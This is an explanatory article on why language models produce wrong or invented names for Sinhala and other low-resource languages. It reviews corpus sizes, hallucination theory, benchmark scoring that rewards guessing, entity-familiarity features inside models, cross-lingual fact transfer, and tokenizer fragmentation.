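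The sizes of these collections can't be added together, because they mostly come from the same web crawls. *SinLlama* (2025), which presents a language model for Sinhala, merged CulturaX with another collection, MADLAD-400, then removed duplicates and noisy sentences. This left 10.7 million sentences, fewer than the 16 million in the cleaned part of MADLAD-400 alone. The published counts also use different units. MADLAD-400 is listed as having 1.9 billion Sinhala "tokens", but that would be 119 per sentence, so they are probably characters. If so, it has about 300 million words.

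The supply of Sinhala text has grown, but the total amount of text used to train models has grown much faster. *BERTifying Sinhala* (2022) used a corpus of 193 million words, which it described as the largest available for Sinhala. FineWeb2 now has more than twice as many Sinhala words. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, they come to about 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.005% of the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3's training.

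Wikipedia, where many facts about places and people are easiest to find, adds little text. De Silva's survey lists one dataset of just over 155,000 filtered sentences from Sinhala Wikipedia, or about 2 million words at the average sentence length in *BERTifying Sinhala*. Sinhala sentences paired with English translations are scarce too. HPLT started with 929,844 pairs and kept 273,430 after filtering and removing duplicates, the fewest of the 50 languages it lists, compared with 9.9 million for Hindi.

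### What the text contains

A word count overstates how much a model can learn from web pages. *NSINA* notes that OSCAR's Sinhala text includes headers, footers and sidebars, which can repeat the same few names on every page of a site. MADLAD-400's cleaning removed more than half of its Sinhala documents, yet *SinLlama* still reports non-Sinhala words in some of the remaining text.

For very small languages, the problem is often that much of the text is religious. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script combinations, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Sinhala is probably not one of these, since it has nearly 1.2 million documents. News sites probably supply much of its text, and they mention ministers and cricketers far more often than village schools.

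Some text in low-resource languages is written by programs. Pew Research Center reports that Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has the second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles despite having relatively few active users. A program called Lsjbot created articles in it. Such articles could be a useful source of village names if the program copies them from a good database. Machine-translated pages are more worrying, because a translation system can misspell a local name or translate it as if it were an ordinary word. A model trained on such pages may then reproduce the bad name. Nobody seems to have measured how much Sinhala web text is machine-translated or AI-written, so its effect on names is unknown.

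### Why do models guess rare facts?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models will produce false statements even if every sentence they learn from is true. Their result concerns "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as who founded a village school. A "systematic" fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows a rule that a model can learn from other numbers.

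The result also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. They assumed that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that the candidate facts missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true.

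Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their version, each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers, so knowing one answer is no help with another. The training text consists of N examples, each of which pairs a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". Every answer has only one spelling. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

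error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each appears in the training text.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It covers the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and equals the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often one appears in the real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pre-training. If the two frequencies differed, raising or lowering the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor would help the model predict its training text better, and pre-training tends to make such easy improvements.

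The proof compares writing an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model can be used for this second task by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, in a test where half the answers are valid and half are random errors. If the training text never mentions a village school's founder, the model has no basis for telling the right name from the wrong ones, so it can't reliably write the right name either.

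### An example with village schools

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences that each name the founder of a village school. Ten villages have seven sentences each, and 30 others have one each. The singleton rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

If we hide one of the 100 sentences at random, there is a 30% chance that the other 99 never mention its village. By the same reasoning, about 30% of new sentences of this kind should concern villages missing from the corpus. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A model could memorise all 100 sentences and still have to guess the founder in about 30% of new cases. The errors occur on villages that the corpus leaves out, and the villages mentioned only once are used to estimate how common those errors will be.

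The rate is a share of sentences rather than villages. In this example, 75% of the 40 villages appear only once, but the estimate is 30% because the other ten appear so often. If users asked mostly about obscure villages, the model would be wrong more than 30% of the time.

With only 100 sentences, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its third term is about 6.3 and an error rate can't exceed 1. It needs far more text:

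| Sentences (N) | Singleton rate | Guaranteed error rate if δ = 0 and E = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | none |
| 1 million | 30% | 18% |
| 10 million | 30% | 26% |

The guarantee also depends on the number of possible answers. Sri Lanka has 25 districts, so a question about a village's district has 24 wrong answers, and the second term lowers the guarantee by about 8 percentage points. A question with only two possible answers has no guarantee at all. Open questions about people's names come closest to the theorem's ideal case, and a wrong guess there is most likely to be an invented entity. A wrong district is almost always a misplaced entity, since the 24 wrong answers are all real districts. But if a model hasn't learned who founded a school, it can combine a common Sinhala given name with a common surname and produce the name of someone who never existed.

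Kalai and colleagues also prove that the estimate is nearly tight. Some calibrated models have an error rate no higher than the singleton rate plus a small correction, or about 31% in the example with a million sentences.

### How well does the theory fit?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which models hallucinated more when more facts occurred only once in the training data, as the theory predicts. It also describes a way to reduce hallucination by deliberately making a model less calibrated, so that it favours facts it has learned well. Simulations are cleaner than a real corpus, where the same fact can appear in many wordings. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that researchers can use the theory to estimate hallucination rates from simple counts of the training data, as long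 as the model is well enough calibrated. Nobody appears to have made such a count for Sinhala.

The guarantee also depends on its assumptions, one of which is roughly that no unseen statement is much more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the correction in Kalai and Vempala's version grows with the size of the corpus until it cancels the bound.

The theory sets only a minimum error rate, and models make many errors that it doesn't explain. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which models were notorious for inventing even though most publications appear many times online. They suggest that a model may have too few parameters to store everything in its training text. Irion County's seat, Mertzon, is a similar case, since its name must appear many times in English text.

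### Does less text mean more wrong names?

A smaller sample of text misses more of a given set of facts. Suppose writers in some language mention a particular village once every 500 million words on average. A corpus the size of FineWeb2's Sinhala corpus would contain about one mention on average, and would miss the village entirely about 36% of the time. One the size of FineWeb2's Hindi corpus would contain about 22 mentions on average and would almost never miss it.

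Removing duplicates from the training text can also reduce a fact's mentions from several to one. Developers have good reasons to do this, but several Sinhala news sites may carry the same report, so it could remove most mentions of a little-known name.

Inconsistent spelling could make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact is written in only one way, and they expect more hallucinations when there are several. If three mentions of a village use three spellings, as can easily happen in Sinhala, a model may learn three rare names instead of a single, more familiar name.

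However, the theory does not address language. A village mentioned once in Sinhala and five times in English counts as having six mentions if the model can use what it learned in English to answer in Sinhala, and one if it can't. The amount of Sinhala training text therefore matters most for facts that appear only in Sinhala or that the model can't carry over from other languages.

A shortage of training text can also cause errors by leaving a model with a poor command of the language, even when it has the facts it needs. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because the output can be checked against the document. Yet Thoresen and Smart found much more hallucination in Icelandic than in English even though they supplied the answers. Missing facts can't explain that gap, so the models probably read or wrote Icelandic less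 well. Sinhala has even less text, so at least small models may well have the same trouble.

### Why does the model answer at all?

A model is likely to guess wrong about a fact that never appeared in its training text. Pre-training partly explains why it guesses instead of saying that it doesn't know. The model learns to imitate human writing, and people seldom write "I don't know who founded this school", so the model seldom writes such sentences either.

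Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would abstain far more often than such answers appear in its training text. Developers can push a model towards abstaining more after pre-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

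Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 25% chance of naming the founder correctly can expect 0.25 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. SinhalaMMLU ranks models by the share of questions they get right, so it also rewards guessing.

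They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and an abstention still scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the 25% guess would lose 6.5 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing still raises their other scores. How strongly benchmark scores influence the way companies train their models is hard to judge from outside.

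Asking a model not to guess doesn't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. The models invented these answers in English, the language with the most training text, so a fact can be rare even where text is plentiful.

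Bang and colleagues' test with made-up animals showed that models also differ greatly in how readily they guess, so the amount of training text doesn't by itself determine how many names a model invents. A model trained on little Sinhala could invent fewer names than one trained on more, if it guesses less readily.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal sign of which entities it can recall facts about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signs in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between.

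A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break such a list down into a few components, chosen from thousands, that are often easier to interpret. They measured how often each component was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Some were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, and the best of these made the distinction for all four types of entity. These general components were mostly in the middle layers.

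One component was active on familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another on unfamiliar ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same happened with the film *12 Angry Men* and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unfamiliar-name components were active more often on these.

The researchers then tested whether the components affected the answers by adding a multiple of one component to the model's internal numbers while it processed a question. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name component in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the component from the model's parameters, it refused much less often.

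Strengthening the familiar-name component had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly overall. In one example, though, the model had refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the component was strengthened. The changes had less effect in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, some parts of it first combine the tokens of the name, and later parts retrieve the requested detail. The unfamiliar-name components weaken the second step by reducing the later parts' attention to the name. The researchers found these components in the model before chat training, and the same components controlled refusals afterwards, so chat training apparently taught the model to use a signal it already had.

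This could explain some invented details about Sri Lankan places. The researchers count a town as known if the model gets two facts about it right. If the familiar-name component is active for Kurunegala, the model may answer a question about who founded a school there even though the founder's name never appeared in its training text. Obscure villages would be more likely to activate the unfamiliar-name component, so a model trained to refuse might invent fewer details about them.

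The paper's examples are in English, and it is an open question whether the signals work equally well for names in Sinhala script. The effect of one extra letter in "Joordan" suggests that they can be sensitive to spelling, so a correct but unusual Sinhala spelling might make a model refuse a question it could answer. A model might also answer a question about a made-up Sinhala name, because such a name consists of the same common syllables as real ones, and a model trained on little Sinhala text may not have learned to tell them apart.

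## Why can a model give the right name in English and a wrong one in another language?

A model can hold a fact and still give a wrong answer in another language. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama 2 model in Chinese for the capital of Canada. It answered "Toronto", although a few steps earlier in its processing, the numbers inside the model had pointed to "Ottawa" in English.

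A shortage of text about a place is different from a shortage of text in a language. If hardly anyone has written about a Sri Lankan village school, a model has nothing to retrieve in any language. But Canada's capital appears many times in the English training text of every large model, so if a model gets it wrong in Sinhala, it has probably failed to transfer the fact from English.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how well English text makes up for missing Persian text. They further trained a small model, pre-trained on English, on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For another version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 subjects, such as Albert Einstein. They then tested 500 facts about these subjects by having the model choose the right answer from five similar options.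 For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, all the options were Iranian cities.

| Persian training text | Correct in English | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 26.0% |
| All of it | 52.6% | 46.6% |
| All except sentences about the subjects | 51.6% | 32.4% |
| All except a similar amount of other text | 54.2% | 47.2% |

Deleting the sentences about the subjects lowered the model's Persian score by 14 points but hardly changed its English score. Deleting other text did no harm. So the model had plenty of Persian and knew many of the facts in English, but could use few of them in Persian. It did best with subjects that were very common in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions barely transferred.

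These models have only 572 million parameters, and larger ones may do better. But if the result holds for Sinhala, English text about a Sri Lankan town only partly makes up for a lack of Sinhala text about it.

### Three steps of recall

To answer a question in Sinhala from knowledge learned in English, a model has to recognise the name in the question, retrieve the fact and write the answer in Sinhala script. The table uses invented answers to show how each step could go wrong if someone asked for the capital of Australia.

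| Step | What goes wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the name | The model confuses Australia with Austria, which has a similar name in Sinhala | Vienna |
| Retrieve the fact | It retrieves Australia's best-known city | Sydney |
| Write the answer | It retrieves Canberra but drops a syllable | "Kanra" |

A wrong answer doesn't always show which step failed. Llama 2 seems to have gone wrong while turning "Ottawa" into Chinese, even though its answer, "Toronto", looks like a failure to retrieve the fact. A later Llama model could have made the same kind of error when it gave the wrong county seats for Irion County.

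### Looking inside the model

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent a token. Only the last layer's numbers determine the output. Wang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which treats an earlier layer's numbers as if they came from the last layer, to see which token the model would write if it stopped at that earlier layer.

They applied it to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) in 12 languages and to BLOOM (560 million) in seven. Sinhala was not among them. In Llama 2, the right answer began to rise in the rankings around layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English version fell while the version in the question's language kept rising. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. BLOOM showed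 a similar pattern, though its middle layers mixed several European languages instead of relying mainly on English.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the last layers with a simple formula. If h is the list of numbers at a late layer, the formula estimates the final list as

f(h) = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed for each language. They fitted these values using only facts that the model already got right. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This supports their explanation, since the formula adds no facts. But it removed only about one in six wrong answers, so either the formula is too crude or most of the errors have another cause.

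In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most errors arise before the model reaches the right answer in English. They tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on 2,862 facts in six languages. The right English answer had appeared in the model's middle layers for only 21.7% of the wrong answers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues focused on facts that the model got right in English, which makes failures in the last step easier to find. Lu and colleagues counted all wrong answers, including those to questions the model may have been unable to answer in any language.

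In some of the 78.3%, the model probably had the knowledge but failed to use it. When Lu and colleagues adjusted the model's internal numbers to strengthen both retrieval and translation, accuracy rose by 19 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. The adjustments were the same for every language and contained no answers to the questions.

Models also seem to make some errors because they fail to recognise names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 models to translate the names in 2,619 facts between 17 languages. The better a model translated the subjects' names between two languages, the more often it got the same facts right in both (the correlation was above 0.7 for every model). This could be because models do everything better in languages they know well, but adding the subject's English name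 to the question also improved the answers, which suggests that failing to recognise the name causes some errors.

Separate evidence suggests that models have parts devoted to particular languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found components active mainly in one language. Removing them made a model much worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on most others. They also warn that the logit lens is often inaccurate except in the last few layers. The evidence that models retrieve facts in English comes from the middle layers, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

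Training can improve access to facts, too. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for answering the same questions correctly in 12 languages. After this training, its accuracy rose by 8.2 points in ten other languages, on a test from which the researchers had removed facts used in the training. The model had probably become better at using facts it had already learned, though practice at answering short questions may have helped.

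### How much knowledge crosses between languages?

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Only German Wikipedia had an article on the answer, Tobias Meister. People checked the 384 questions and their translations into the other 11 languages, and the models had to answer from memory. The languages include Hindi but not Sinhala.

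The most recent scores come from *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models. In the table, "source language" means the language of the original article.

| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |
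| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 19.8% | 58.8 | 63.8 |

The transfer score is the percentage of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in another language. Bajpai and colleagues argue that it penalises models for being unreliable in general. If a model answered every question correctly half the time, whatever the language, its transfer score would be only 50%.

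Their adjusted score avoids this by asking each question ten times. If s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t is the average share in the others, they find the value of m for which

t ≈ m × s

fits best across all the questions. The score is m as a percentage, so 100 means that changing the language makes no difference on average. GPT-OSS-120B does well on this measure despite knowing few of the answers. Its main problem with these questions is a lack of knowledge, and the language matters less.

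Sharing a script makes a large difference. Across the 20 models, the adjusted score averaged 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. There was no such gap in tests of maths and general academic knowledge. Related languages often share a script, which could explain part of the difference, but Goldman and colleagues found that Indonesian did about as well as the European languages that use the Latin alphabet. This suggests that Sinhala may do poorly, because it shares its script with no other language in these tests.

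Writing the answer in another language is probably not the main problem for strong models. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage, its transfer score rose from 62.3 to 96.0, so once it had the answer, it could usually express it in another language. Naming the source language alone raised the score to 70.0. In Bajpai and colleagues' results, there is also a gap on questions whose answer is a year, with 31.4% correct in the source language and 23.2% in the others. Trouble with spelling names can't explain this gap, because a year needs no transliteration.

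Reasoning before answering also helps. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's adjusted score from 60.4 to 81.7. About 96% of the reasoning was in English, but the researchers did not see the model translate whole questions into English first.

Transfer scores from different tests are not comparable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5 in the original ECLeKTic study but 74.7 on *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), which asks about music, films and sports. Scores evidently depend heavily on the choice of questions, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for Sri Lankan place names.

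### Jaffna or Yapanaya?

A model can also retrieve the right place but write its name in a form that a test rejects or that Sinhala speakers don't use. The third column below shows forms that a model might write.

| Place | Usual Sinhala name | Another form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurunegala | කුරුණෑගල | කුරුනෑගල | The other letter for "n", which sounds the same |
| Washington | වොෂින්ටන් | වොෂිංටන් | A different sign for the "n" sound |
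| Jaffna | යාපනය ("Yapanaya") | ජැෆ්නා ("Jaffna") | The English name spelled by sound |
| Mount Lavinia | ගල්කිස්ස ("Galkissa") | ලැවීනියා කන්ද ("Lavinia Kanda") | The English name translated as "Lavinia hill" |

Most readers would accept the alternative spellings of Kurunegala and Washington, but an exact-match test would not. It would even reject the Sinhala name of Trincomalee if the zero-width joiner were missing. "Lavinia Kanda" is worse, because a reader might search for it on a Sinhala map, find nothing and conclude that the model had made it up. The model would have identified the right suburb of Colombo, and its only mistake would be not using the suburb's Sinhala name.

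Translation programs make similar mistakes when researchers use them to prepare tests. Datta and colleagues found that some programs turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". One treated "Rd" in "Kingston Rd" as two separate letters instead of "Road". The researchers chose a better translator, and about 90% of the translations they checked were correct. Most of the remaining errors were typing mistakes or variant spellings of names.

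Different grading methods produce opposite errors. Liu and colleagues accepted only the exact reference name, which penalises variant spellings. Bajpai and colleagues used three models as judges and told them to ignore typing errors in a person's name if the name was clearly the same. This is sensible for measuring knowledge, but it hides malformed names. They also checked the judges only on questions with a year as the answer, so it is unclear how well they handle names in different scripts.

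### When English is the weaker language

For local facts, English may be the worse language to ask in. In Oji and colleagues' experiment, subjects connected with Iran or the Persian-speaking world were about as common in the Persian text as the other subjects. In the English text, they had a median of 284 mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. The model trained without Persian sentences about the subjects, which could learn about them only from English, got 60.6% of the general facts right in English but only 21.1% of the Persian-related ones, about what guessing would achieve.

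ECLeKTic gives similar evidence. About 90% of its questions come from Wikipedias in languages other than English, and all 20 models did at least slightly better in the source language than in the others on average. These averages combine all the other languages, so they don't show how English in particular compares.

When Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly gave a fact from a Hindi article in Hindi, it also gave it correctly in other languages 78.6% of the time. When it correctly gave a fact from an article in another language in that language, it gave it correctly in Hindi only 59.6% of the time. One possible reason is that a lot of English text covers Indian subjects, even those without an English Wikipedia article. Facts documented mainly in Sinhala may have less coverage in English.

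The same problem can arise when a model has documents to read. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of Wikipedia articles about the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Each question asked about a fact missing from the English article. Commercial models did about equally well whether the question was in English or the other language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English, even though the articles were the same.

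Ki and colleagues also changed the English articles to contradict the others. The models then tended to follow the article in the language of the question. If the Sinhala and English articles about a temple gave different founders, a user could get one name by asking in Sinhala and another by asking in English.

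## Is the tokenizer or the corpus to blame?

Languages with little text also tend to have high fertility, meaning many tokens per word, because developers build tokenizers from samples of the same uneven text they use to train models. If models do badly in a language with both problems, such as Sinhala, the cause could be the fragmented words, the shortage of text or both, and a correlation between fertility and errors can't show which.

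Researchers can try to separate the effects of the tokenizer and the training text by adjusting statistically for the amount of text, or by training models that differ only in their tokenizer or only in their text. They have used all of these methods, but have almost never measured hallucinations when doing so.

### Fertility and accuracy in African languages

In *The Token Tax* (2025, revised 2026), Lundin, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. They could calculate fertility for ten of the models. They fitted 50 straight lines to accuracy against fertility, one for each of these ten models in each of five subjects.

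All 50 slopes were negative, so accuracy was lower where words took more tokens. Tested individually, 24 slopes were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, 12 remained significant. The steepest slope was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 18.5 points lower. The link was weakest for questions about global facts, where no slope remained significant after the correction.

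The 50 results are less independent than they look, because every model answered the same questions in the same languages. They also can't establish a cause. Lundin and colleagues warn that "fertility is confounded with training-data availability and we do not separate the two".

Two of the models tested show that a language's fertility doesn't by itself determine accuracy. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3, with the same tokenizer. V3 scored 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scored only 22.9 points lower. The gap was a third smaller after further training, even though the words still took as many tokens. This doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause, since reasoning may help a model work around badly split words.

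Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more hallucination. Across the 30 languages that ul Islam and colleagues studied, the amount of text in a language did not correlate with its hallucination rate.

### Adjusting for the amount of text

A regression with two predictors can test whether fertility still matters among languages with similar amounts of text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) ran one on the internal activations of Qwen3-32B. Their paper, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examines whether the model represents its role as a helpful assistant the same way across 31 languages.

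For each language, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its ordinary answers, then subtracted the average over answers in which it played a character, such as a merchant or an alien. In languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, the resulting vector was shorter and its direction was less similar to that of the English vector.

Fragmentation could have caused this pattern, because averaging over many tiny tokens may blur their meaning. Fertility correlated with the length (-0.755) and the similarity to English (-0.875). When Yoo and colleagues put fertility and web share into the same regression, web share still predicted both measures. Fertility no longer predicted the length (p = 0.544), but it still predicted the similarity (p = 0.005), with a coefficient almost as large as web share's.

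So the amount of text seems to matter in its own right, and fertility may too. Swahili is some further evidence for the role of text, because its arrow was the least like the English one even though Swahili uses Latin letters and so avoids the cuts that Qwen3's tokenizer makes at vowel signs in Hindi or Tamil.

However, Common Crawl is only a stand-in for the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3, which surely contained a larger share of Chinese. Fertility may partly reflect Alibaba's real mixture of languages, in which case it could predict the similarity even if fragmentation did no harm. The arrows are also internal representations of a persona, and Yoo and colleagues did not test whether the model got any facts or names wrong.

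### When a megabyte holds fewer words

Language models tend to predict text less well in languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts, than in languages such as English. An earlier paper, *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024), tested whether tokenizers or the amount of training text could explain the gap.

Arnett and Bergen found that the number of tokens a tokenizer needed for a text did not correlate with how well the model predicted it. They then examined models whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for the bytes each language needs. A language that takes three times as many bytes as English for the same content got three times as many megabytes of text. This adjustment matters for Sinhala because a megabyte of Sinhala holds only about a third as many words as a megabyte of English.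 In the adjusted models, the gap between the two kinds of language was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077), and they concluded that differences in the amount of text had caused the gap.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) object in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that too much had changed at once. The adjusted models also differed from the earlier ones in their tokenizers and the languages they covered. Only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A p-value of 0.077 is also weak evidence that a gap has disappeared, because a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one test in 13.

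Poelman and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of models with the same language, tokenizer, architecture and test, but different amounts of training text. Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment came close to this by removing training text and keeping the same tokenizer. Missing text can therefore cause wrong answers without any change in how the tokenizer splits words, at least in a small model.

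### Does more text cure fragmentation?

The letters-only rule sets a minimum level of fragmentation that more text can't lower, so a shortage of text isn't the only cause. Regmi and colleagues encountered this limit while building a tokenizer for Nepali and English. Nepali words took about 4.4 tokens each, and that number didn't change when they twice added more Nepali to the tokenizer's sample.

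To test this, they then trained tokenizers on samples that were between 5% and 95% Nepali, once with the letters-only rule and once with a repaired rule that also accepts vowel signs. They kept everything else the same.

| Nepali share of the sample | Letters only, tokens per word | Letters and marks, tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.84 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 4.76 | 1.47 |

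Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, varied by 1.7% of its lowest value with the letters-only rule and by 33.9% with the repaired rule. If adding text brings no improvement, a developer therefore has reason to suspect the rule.

DeepSeek V3's high token counts for Sinhala show that the repaired rule is not enough by itself. Even the smallest Nepali share in the table, 5%, is about 500 times Sinhala's share of large web collections. Sinhala would probably stay more fragmented than the Nepali in the table unless developers gave Sinhala a larger share.

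### Bits per byte

The next question is whether fewer tokens per word make a better model. Researchers can't simply compare how well two models predict their next token, because the models have different tokens. They use bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

P(text) is the probability the model gives the whole text. Suppose a model gives the name Kurunegala a probability of 1/64 at some point in a sentence. Since 64 is 2⁶, the name accounts for 6 bits. It takes up 24 bytes in Sinhala script, so the result is 0.25 bits per byte, whether the tokenizer uses one token or seven. Measured per token, the result would be 6 bits with one token and less than 1 bit with seven, so the fragmented version would look far better even though the model gave the name the same probability.

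A lower figure means better prediction. It also means better compression, because a program could use the model's predictions to store the text in about that many bits. The measure works best for comparisons within one language. The bytes that only identify a South Asian script are easy to predict, so a model's figure is much lower for Nepali than for English even if the model is better at English.

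Bits per byte is an average over the whole text, so a model can improve its score by predicting common words and grammatical endings better, without learning any new names.

### Three models for Nepali

Regmi and colleagues trained three models with 268 million parameters each on Nepali and English. The models differed only in their tokenizer and the amount of training text.

| Run | Rule | Training tokens | Nepali, bits per byte | English, bits per byte |
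|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| B | Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| C | Letters only | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

Run B compressed Nepali 4.43% better than run A with the same computing power. But run B's tokens were longer, so the same number of them covered about 1.6 times as much text. Run B might have done better only because it was trained on more text.

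Run C tested this by giving the letters-only tokenizer as much text as run B had, which took 1.59 times as much computing. This removed about 86% of the difference in Nepali. Most of the better tokenizer's benefit therefore seems to come from fitting more text into the same amount of computing.

Run B still did 0.65% better than run C in Nepali, despite using less computing power. In English, where the rule makes no difference, run C did better, as expected from its extra training. Regmi and colleagues conclude that the repaired tokenizer's benefit goes beyond letting the model read more text.

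They trained each model only once, with one random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting point. They accept that a 0.65% gap is too small to rely on, and base their argument on which model scored better. But chance can also change the ranking of two models with close scores. For a rough comparison, Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, retrained several larger models with different seeds, and their scores typically varied by about 0.0011 bits per byte. Two such runs would typically differ by about 0.0015, and the gap between runs B and C is 0.0026. That gap may be real, but a few more runs would be needed to tell.

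For Sinhala, the comparison between runs B and C is probably more relevant, because a large developer can already train on all the available Sinhala text. Many current models also use GPT-4's milder rule, so they have less to gain from a repair than run A did.

### Dozens of tokenizers

Meister's main experiment compared many more tokenizers, using models with 1.27 billion parameters each, trained on the same mixture of text in 31 languages. In the main analysis of 29 tokenizers, higher fertility in a language went with slightly worse prediction. An increase of one standard deviation in fertility was associated with a score 0.018 bits per byte worse, or about 1.5%.

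The relationship reversed when Meister averaged over 215 languages, 184 of which were absent from the training text. Tokenizers with higher fertility then tended to have better (lower) bits-per-byte scores, with a correlation of -0.57.

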